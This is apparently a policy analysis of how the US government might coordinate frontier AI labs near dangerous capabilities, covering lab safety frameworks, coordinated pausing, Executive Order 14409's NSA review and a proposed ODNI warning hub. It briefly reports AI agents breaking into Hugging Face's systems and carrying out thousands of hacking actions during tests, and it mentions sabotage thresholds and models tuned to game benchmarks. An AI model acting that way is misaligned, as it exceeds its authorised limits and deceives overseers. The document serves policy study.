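# Government coordination of frontier AI labs near dangerous capabilities: proposals, legal obstacles and precedents in the United States

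## Why several labs would need the government to coordinate, and which agencies could

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (SpaceXAI). Several are approaching, at about the same time, the ability to build models that could do serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon. Each lab has its own rules for what to do when its models reach that point, but one lab's safeguard does little to protect the public if a rival sells the same ability without it. Government coordination here means that a public body gets the labs to respond in the same way. It might warn them all of the same danger, persuade or require them to hold back the same kind of model, or set one security standard for all of them.

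### Capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards should apply. Labs set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are public documents where a company lists what it will do if a model turns out to have a given ability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a person with basic technical training to make a known biological threat. It reaches Critical when it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened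 target given only a high-level goal. The framework requires safeguards before a High model is released, and during development as well for a Critical one. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets different thresholds from OpenAI's. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage the people who rely on them, and one is for automated research. None covers hacking. Even where the two companies watch for the same capability, they measure it differently. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress that plausibly comes from automation, or for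 models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost. Google DeepMind (2025) uses Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 added lower "tracked" levels that trigger an assessment earlier. The same model could therefore cross a threshold at one lab and none at another.

The measures that follow, usually called mitigations, range from cheap to very expensive. Labs guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. For models that could help create novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the standard for misuse risks builds on the second level. Labs also train models to refuse dangerous requests, screen inputs and outputs, and limit the riskiest functions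 to vetted users. They can also delay a release, or slow or stop training.

OpenAI did nearly all of this in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also stopped some frontier training for two weeks after other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had built a working attack that escaped a hardened browser and another that gave an ordinary user of a hardened operating system full control of the machine. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Its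 *Safety overview* (2026) records that it released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI made all of those decisions itself. Under its framework, a committee of company leaders makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions, including how much risk to accept. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, conceded that frontier labs largely set their own rules for frontier risks, and asked Congress for mandatory rules.

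The evaluation group METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight set conditions for halting development. xAI and Amazon were among the four companies whose policies did not. Anthropic was one of the eight, but it has since given up the unconditional form of its promise to halt.

### Why a lab will not hold back alone

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with one list of what it plans to do regardless of what others do, and another of what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following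 them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

OpenAI has a clause for the same situation, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must publicly admit the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its security measures provide their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

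In a simple game, two labs, A and B, each have a dangerous model and must choose whether to hold it back or release it. The numbers are invented and stand for how well each lab does.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If lab B holds back, lab A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. Releasing is better by 1 in both cases, so A releases whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the labs in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition stating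 that no lab could slow down alone.

Without a penalty, releasing gains a lab exactly 1 whatever the other lab does, so any expected penalty above 1 makes holding back the better choice. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that somebody detects the release. If it is 1.5, for example, releasing yields 2.5 instead of 4 when the other lab holds back, which is less than the 3 from holding back too. When the other lab releases, releasing yields −0.5 instead of 1, which is less than the 0 from holding back. If the penalty itself is 2, the chance of detection has to be above one half. If inspectors would catch only one release in ten, the penalty has to be above 10. Weak checking therefore forces the government to threaten sanctions so large that few people will believe it would impose them.

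The penalty must also apply to both labs. If it applies only to A, A holds back, but B releases its dangerous model because it gets 4 by releasing and only 3 by holding back. A then gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it would have had with no rule. American officials and labs have the same worry about China, because a rule that binds every American lab may still leave out a capable developer there.

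OpenAI held Astra back for a few weeks with nobody forcing it, so the game between A and B exaggerates the pressure on real labs against short delays. Labs also have their own reasons for caution, such as lawsuits, reputation and the fear of their model escaping their control. If those reasons cut the reward for releasing alone from 4 to 2, holding back becomes the best response to a rival that holds back. Each lab then mainly needs to know what the other is doing, and a trusted go-between might be enough without any penalty.

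Some promises in Anthropic's policy fit this milder version. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor near the most advanced level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match them or delay. If it has a clear lead, it will also delay as needed while the lead lasts. In the hardest case, where a close rival has weak safeguards, the company says only that it would strongly consider pausing. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A government agency with inside access to all the labs could supply that information. I think information would not be enough for longer and costlier pauses, and the original numbers are the better guide to those.

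### Coordinated pausing, as proposed in 2023

Researchers had worked on such arrangements well before any lab declared a model Critical. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* set out a five-step scheme. First, labs test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its lab pauses work on it. The other labs then receive a warning and pause work on similar models. The first lab investigates and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold. The pause would cover training, release and the publication of related research, and labs would also restrict access to similar models already in use. Labs therefore could not publish the weights of frontier models, because they could not restrict access to them afterwards.

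They described four versions, which differ mostly in who holds the power.

| Version | Who checks | Who warns the other labs | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody formally; public pressure and whistleblowers | Published test results | Each lab for itself |
| Mutual agreement | The labs, with contractual penalties | The lab whose model failed | The labs together |
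| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett ranked the voluntary version last and considered it useful only until something firmer was possible. It was close to what labs already did, but a single lab that stayed out might be enough to cause severe harm. A contract between labs adds a penalty, but a lab can pay the fine and carry on, and an agreement among rivals to hold back products may violate competition law. With a shared auditor, each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside body, which applies the same tests and thresholds to every lab. Alaga and Schuett thought this was close to the best balance between what is desirable and what labs might accept, but they doubted that companies would give one auditor so much power over their revenue. A legal requirement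 is the only version that would bind labs that refuse to join.

OpenAI's handling of Astra included testing, a partial pause, new safeguards and a decision to resume. Compared with this scheme, it lacked coordination, because OpenAI's Critical rating did not oblige other labs to do anything. The labs also had no shared definition of what would count as Critical. OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared standards on 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*. One of its principles is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each successive threshold. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

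### The agencies that could convene the labs

Alaga and Schuett did not specify a regulator, but they mentioned that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, might use its existing powers. American proposals in 2026 more often name the security agencies, the Commerce Department and the White House.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's classified and military networks, known as national security systems. It can issue binding directives to the agencies that run those networks, but it has no general power to regulate companies. Because the NSA knows hacking, Executive Order 14409 of 2026 has its director determine the cyber threshold for a "covered frontier model" and lets the agency see models early.

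The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets their priorities and prepares their common budget. It can pool what those agencies know about a threat, including foreign attempts to steal model weights. It does not regulate companies.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. It can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies. It mostly warns and advises private companies, though it has some narrow subpoena powers, for example to find out who owns an internet-connected system with a known flaw.

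The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It tests AI models and develops methods for measuring their risks. It works with labs through voluntary agreements and cannot require them to take part.

Two White House bodies work across departments. The National Cyber Director, an office that Congress created in 2021, advises the president on cybersecurity, leads the national cyber strategy and reviews agencies' cyber budgets. The National Security Council brings the president together with the main security and foreign policy officials, and its staff settles disagreements between departments. Either body can call a meeting that the labs' chief executives will attend, but neither can order a company to do anything on its own authority.

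So none of the six agencies has a general power to make a lab secure its weights, hold back a model or stop a training run. CISA's subpoenas come closest, but they can compel only information. Surveillance law can require communications companies to hand over data for intelligence collection, but it gives no control over how a lab builds its models. In terms of the game, these agencies can make detection more likely, but the penalty has to come from the president or a department acting under a particular statute, or from a new law.

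### Seven questions for any arrangement

The proposals and precedents differ in more than their choice of agency. Seven questions make them comparable.

1. **Who convenes the labs?** An agency with technical knowledge may lack the standing to bring chief executives together, and the White House may have the opposite problem.
2. **What triggers action?** It could be a test result, an incident, a lab's own warning or an official's judgment.
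3. **Which measures follow?** Sharing a warning costs a lab almost nothing, and pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which the most capable models improve, could cost it billions.
4. **Which labs does it cover?** One capable developer outside the arrangement can undo it.
5. **On what legal authority does it rest?** This decides whether a lab can refuse, and whether rivals may talk to each other about holding back at all.
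6. **How does anyone check compliance?** A company's word, an auditor with access to the models and a government inspector give very different chances of detection.
7. **How does it end?** Alaga and Schuett suggested setting the bar for resuming work higher than the bar for pausing it, and they expected that whoever makes the decision would need discretion.

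## The 2026 executive order: the NSA sets a threshold and sees models early

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws with unprecedented speed, but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a small group of American technology firms and financial institutions whose software underpins much of the internet and other critical infrastructure, so that they could repair their systems first. US intelligence agencies tried the model on their own networks. It found flaws in highly secure government systems within hours, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Senator Mark Warner told a June hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". However, the official who spoke to Finley said that finding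 the flaws did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

Until then the administration had opposed most AI safety rules. On his first day in office, President Donald Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that asked developers to test their models for safety. After Mythos, the Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups. It also discussed a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not be able to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

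While drafting the order, officials controlled Mythos case by case. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described this as a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model. The White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from adding companies to Glasswing. It did not give the same scrutiny to OpenAI's wider access programme for GPT-5.5, although tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute had found that model almost as capable as Mythos.

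The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies also fought over who would do the testing. Commerce wanted to keep the lead it had through CAISI, its testing centre. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

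Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives. The draft invited companies to give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. He called the ceremony off hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that between the previous evening and that morning he had spoken to Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, an investor who had stepped down as his AI adviser in March. Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Some sources in Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones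 signing of AI executive order* (2026) instead attributed the postponement to several chief executives being unable to come.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later, on 2 June. Just Security pointed out that the final text had a 30-day window and a new clause disclaiming any mandate. Those changes addressed Sacks's complaint about delay and, on paper, his complaint about licensing. They could not resolve his worry about a future administration, because any president can replace an executive order with a stricter one.

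### Section 3, step by step

Section 2 of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with government networks and creates a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3, the part that concerns the labs, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to build a secret test and a voluntary procedure based on it.

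The test is a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking. The NSA director sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting others in the Defense Department, the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department is not on that list and has only a consulting role in the section as a whole, so the intelligence agencies largely won the argument over who would test models.

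The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model meets the threshold. Developers can "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether theirs does. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads the order as giving the NSA director the final decision here too, and so does the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening the order. Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can comment on federal standards.

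Once a model counts as covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The order counts the 30 days back from that release, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* noted that public release typically comes after the partner phase. If a lab gave the government 30 days and its partners another 30, the public would get the model 60 days after the government did. The phrase "up to" sets no minimum, so a lab could offer a single day.

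The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, but the order contains no criteria for choosing the partners. Ropes & Gray saw a commercial problem, since the chosen firms could receive the most capable models before their competitors.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so an agency cannot use section 3 to refuse a release. Under a standard clause near the end, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a lab could not sue under it if reviewers had its model for 45 days.

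### Releases that changed before the procedure existed

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its separate export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a limited version of Mythos that Anthropic had just released widely. Anthropic took both models offline to comply. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Even parts of the NSA, which was supposed to be building the hacking benchmark, lost access to Mythos 5 that month (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026). That dispute began earlier in the year, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain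 risk.

On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers, although by OpenAI's own account the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had planned an open launch. OpenAI accepted the limit as a temporary step but said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default". On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch about 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

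These are the clearest cases of the government changing a release, and all happened before the agencies had finished the voluntary procedure. They are evidence of what the administration could get by asking or by using other powers, but not much evidence of how section 3 works.

### The August framework

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft and jointly asked to remain free to run A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product and compare the results. The White House agreed, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*.

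On 4 August officials took companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia through the text but decided not to publish it. The order did not require them to withhold it, since it makes only the benchmarking process classified. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, whose accounts Axios published that day in *Scoop* (2026). They described a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, with no clear definition of the last two criteria. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Several offices would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to bring models as close to release as possible.

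The term "closed-source" leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework reportedly states explicitly that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Officials told the industry that they might still include open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

Nobody has published a list of the labs that joined. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), but Campus Technology noted that the White House announced no agreements and that no participant had publicly described one. Meta's participation is also unclear. In June the White House was still urging it to submit models for voluntary review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Meta attended a briefing in August,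 but that does not establish that it handed over a model. Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, without saying which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Little is publicly known about the results either. No public evidence ties OpenAI's delay of Astra in August to a designation by the NSA. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking who would classify models as security risks, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework's text. The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It was also unclear whether a lab that takes part can share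 the same model with a foreign government.

### How it differs from CAISI's agreements

The government already had a way to test models before release. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

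| | Section 3 of the order | CAISI agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **Who leads** | The NSA director on the threshold; several offices in the review | CAISI, in the Commerce Department |
| **What triggers a review** | A classified cyber threshold, if the lab agrees | The lab shares a model |
| **What testers look for** | Advanced cyber abilities | Risks from cyberattacks to military misuse |
| **When** | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before public release, and again afterwards |
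| **Which labs** | No public list | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| **Power to block a release** | None | None |

CAISI's agreements are broader because they let its staff examine risks other than hacking and test a model again after release, when users have had time to find new ways to misuse it. But Kahn pointed out that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced hacking expertise of some security agencies.

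CAISI's position is also precarious. Congress has never written the centre into law. Chris Fall became director in the spring after officials forced out his predecessor, Collin Burns, within days, reportedly because of Burns's ties to Anthropic. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the Commerce Department's announcement of the May agreements disappeared from its website within a week or so. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

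The roles of CAISI and the NSA overlap. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to lead national security assessments of models, according to Tom's Hardware. Less than a year later, the order gave the central decision to the NSA. A lab with a strong new model could now be tested by both CAISI, which has broader interests, and the NSA, which has better access to classified information, and neither has to accept the other's findings.

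### What a review before release can miss

The order's threshold covers only hacking, which Anthropic's own thresholds leave out. A general model good enough to help design a pathogen will often be good at hacking too, in which case the NSA would see it, but the benchmark would still test only the hacking. The reported August definition, which includes the open-ended phrase "national security risks", may cover more than the order does. If so, the secrecy matters more, because biologists outside the government cannot tell whether anyone is assessing models for biological risks.

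The review comes too late to cover much of the use of models inside the labs. According to a Hugging Face analysis that Mitchell cited, OpenAI's agents carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July, in an incident that involved an unreleased model. A reviewer who first sees a nearly finished model a month before release would be too late to address such incidents. The practice is narrower than the order, which allows developers to approach the government about models "under development". The limits on employees during the review may help a little. Nolan took them to mean that a lab's own staff would lose some access to the model. That would be a rare restriction on internal use, but it would last 30 days at most and begin after months of work with the model.

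Leaving out open models is harder to defend on security grounds. A company can switch off or restrict a closed model if a problem emerges after release, as Anthropic did with Fable. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for open models. The framework's reported protection for open models "once they've been released" would not stop the government from testing them beforehand. The usual reply is that the most worrying open models are Chinese, and Moonshot or Alibaba would not submit theirs anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy made this point in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and argued that restricting the use of Chinese models would require other tools. That is a fair answer for Chinese models, but it does not explain why the scheme should exclude an American developer such as Nvidia.

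The order also gives the government no power to refuse a release, and Section 3 adds no penalty to offset what a lab gains by releasing a dangerous model. A lab can ignore the invitation, and the order gives inspectors no way to discover that it has withheld a covered model. The access logs protect a lab's secrets by recording who handles a model after the lab submits it, but they don't cover models that were never submitted.

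The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that there is still a penalty, because the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other lab and made the programme "voluntary" in name only. The timing gives this some support, since OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic lost its models. But OpenAI said it was combining stronger safeguards with a phased release because of uncertainty about the model's abilities.

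Even if the threat was real, it was a poor substitute for a rule, because a penalty changes a lab's decisions only if the penalty depends on what the lab does. Anthropic had voluntarily restricted Mythos, shared it with the government and pitched Fable as the safer version, and it still received the harshest treatment. A rival could reasonably conclude that good relations with the White House matter more than careful testing. When the administration chose GPT-5.6's first customers, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, similarly complained that it was deciding company by company who got access.

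### The case for a voluntary scheme at the NSA

The danger a hacking model adds depends on what attackers can already do and which systems are already weak, and much of that information is secret. The NSA knows what foreign intelligence services can break into and which unpatched flaws would open military networks. It can also try a model on classified systems, as the intelligence agencies did with Mythos. A civilian tester without clearances might rate a model as harmless because it found nothing new on public test systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to such models. He also wanted Commerce to have a role.

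It is also reasonable to keep the benchmark itself secret. A published set of hacking tasks would help attackers measure and improve their own tools, and a lab could train its model to do well or badly on those tasks.

Voluntary access has advantages. The agencies built the scheme in two months without waiting for Congress. Even if no release is ever delayed, hospitals, banks and utilities that get a model early can repair flaws before criminals have the same tool. Glasswing was based on this idea before the order existed. The leading labs also had reasons to cooperate, since they wanted to get defensive tools to defenders faster and to avoid harsher rules. A lab that already plans a staged release may lose very little by giving the NSA a month of access.

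These arguments justify a secret test and early access, but not a secret procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but said there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Telling companies the time limits, the appeals process and the criteria for trusted partners would not reveal how to carry out a cyberattack.

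The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposed that research centres already under contract to the Defense Department, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the AI labs. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The arrangement would take time and money, but it would keep the classified expertise and remove much of the reason for distrust. The assessors would still depend on the Defense Department for their contracts, so they would be more independent of the AI labs than of the NSA.

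Section 3 does little to let the NSA coordinate the labs, although an agency that saw every lab's best model could be a useful go-between. The section provides for nondisclosure terms to protect each lab's secrets, and it allows the agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". It does not tell the NSA to warn one lab that another has crossed the threshold, or to ask one lab to take the same precautions as another.

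## The proposal to make the intelligence director the hub for warnings and responses

Executive Order 14409 makes nobody responsible for telling one lab that another has built something dangerous. In May 2026, shortly before Trump signed the order, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) combine the government's information about AI risks and send out warnings. The memo, *After Mythos* by Rosen and Covino, treated Mythos as one sign of a longer trend and said biological dangers were likely to follow. Four of its ten recommendations together amount to a warning system, although the memo never presents them as a single design.

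### How the warnings would work

The White House would make ODNI the "federal fusion point" for AI risk information, the office that receives and combines reports from different sources. ODNI would contribute classified intelligence about threats, and CAISI would contribute company reports and outside testers' findings. ODNI would then pass warnings to CISA and other agencies that defend against attacks, to the chief AI officers of federal departments, and to industry.

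ODNI would also work with CAISI and the National Cyber Director on a set of indicators, which are measurable signs that AI capabilities are approaching a dangerous threshold. Intelligence analysts have long used this method to anticipate attacks. They decide beforehand which troop or supply movements would come before an invasion, then watch for them. Rosen and Covino want ODNI and the National Security Council to attach responses to the indicators in advance. Their two examples are stronger export controls and more investment in automated defences.

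Agreeing on responses early could avoid some of the improvisation of June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models and then let them return by the end of the month. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) called that episode a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went. Hersman, a GovAI researcher, used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction.

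A third recommendation is for CAISI to negotiate agreements to test models that labs use only internally. Its existing agreements seem to cover only models that a lab intends to release, according to Rosen and Covino, but labs often give their most capable models to their own staff first and may never release them. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents strengthened the case for testing internal models because it involved an unreleased model.

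For emergencies, the memo proposes a National AI Reserve Corps of outside experts who already have security clearances. The government could call them up as "special government employees", a status for temporary staff. When an AI incident passed a set level of severity, a Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats (REACT) would bring these experts together to assess the danger and the plans for responding to it.

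### Two labs cross an indicator in the same week

Suppose labs A and B each have a model that only their own staff use. The indicator is a trial in which people with basic biology training try to plan the production of a known pathogen, and the model raises their success rate above an agreed level. Lab A has signed one of the new agreements with CAISI, whose testers find on Monday that A's model meets the indicator. On Thursday, researchers at lab B, which has no agreement, get the same result with their model.

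CAISI passes A's result to ODNI, but nobody outside B learns of B's result unless B chooses to report it, because the memo relies on voluntary agreements. B may well choose not to. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warned in *The Next Mythos Moments* that, after the government's treatment of Mythos, executives who discovered a dangerous biological capability might hesitate to approach the administration. The NSA's review would not find B's model either, since its benchmark tests hacking and B has no release planned.

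If B does report, ODNI knows that both models have crossed the threshold, which neither lab knows. A single crossing could come from an oddity in A's training or a fault in the test. Two in one week suggest that the technology in general has reached this point and that a third American lab may be close. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier, which gives a rough idea of how long the government has to prepare. ODNI could also ask the intelligence agencies whether any terrorist group or foreign weapons programme wants this kind of help, and whether anyone is trying to steal the two models' weights. No lab could find that out alone, so the hub would be most useful here.

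The warning would then go mostly to the wrong people. CISA protects computer networks, and a department's chief AI officer mainly oversees the department's own use of AI. Rosen and Covino name no health agency. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that a few weeks' head start may be enough to fix software, but vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer. So early warning is more useful in biology than in hacking, but only if it reaches the people who would order the vaccines and equipment.

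The memo also leaves unclear whether A and B would learn about each other. It provides a channel to industry for threat information, but no rule on whether ODNI may tell one company what it has learned from another. Without one, ODNI would have to choose between keeping A's commercial secret and warning a rival that is about to make the same discovery.

The next step is the response agreed with the National Security Council. Both of the memo's examples are actions the government would take itself, and neither involves A or B changing anything. Export controls are usually a way to slow foreign rivals, although the Commerce Department showed in June that it could also use them against an American lab. Rosen and Covino also put the indicators under a recommendation about adversaries' AI, so an official who took that heading literally could conclude that two American models do not trigger any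 response.

REACT might not convene either, because its trigger is an incident and nobody has yet misused either model. If officials stretched the definition of an incident, the council could call in biologists and AI researchers within days, but it could only advise. Rosen and Covino do not specify who would chair it, who would decide that an incident was severe enough, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Such conflicts would be common, since many of the people who best understand B's model work for B or its competitors.

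The government could still ask both labs to voluntarily allow more tests, let the NSA look for intruders, and devote some of their computing power to research on biological defences, as the memo recommends. The memo does not propose asking labs to restrict a model's internal use, delay its release or slow its development. Each lab would follow its own safety framework on those questions, so A might restrict access to its model while B's staff kept using theirs. The memo also sets no condition for ending the alert.

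In the game between A and B, the hub could tell the government which lab was holding back, but it would not reliably tell the other lab, and it would add no penalty. The National Security Council could fill part of this gap by also agreeing on responses with the labs. For example, each lab could promise that, if its model crossed the biological indicator, it would limit access to a few named staff until CAISI had tested new safeguards. The labs would have to sign up before the crisis, and competition law would have to permit the agreement.

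### An enlarged CAISI instead

An earlier plan would make one civilian agency responsible for both testing and warnings. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from around mid-2025, proposed turning CAISI into a much larger "CAISI+" inside the Commerce Department. By law, the CAISI+ director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put AI threats into the President's Daily Brief (a secret intelligence summary), issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through the council's emergency channels, and call emergency meetings of the council's committees of deputies or cabinet-level principals.

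With CAISI+, the people who tested A's model on Monday could warn the White House without going through ODNI. That would save time and reduce the risk that a technical finding arrives without its caveats. It would also give the head of a centre inside a standards institute the unusual power to call meetings that the national security adviser normally calls. The centre's head would still depend on the intelligence agencies, because an AI threat would go into the Daily Brief only when "intelligence indicates imminent or critical risks".

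| | *After Mythos* | CAISI+ |
|---|---|---|
| **Who convenes** | ODNI combines reports; REACT gathers experts | The CAISI+ director |
| **What triggers action** | Capability indicators; for REACT, a severe incident | A severe threat, in the director's judgment |
| **Which measures follow** | Export controls, spending on defences, expert advice | Warnings and emergency assessments |
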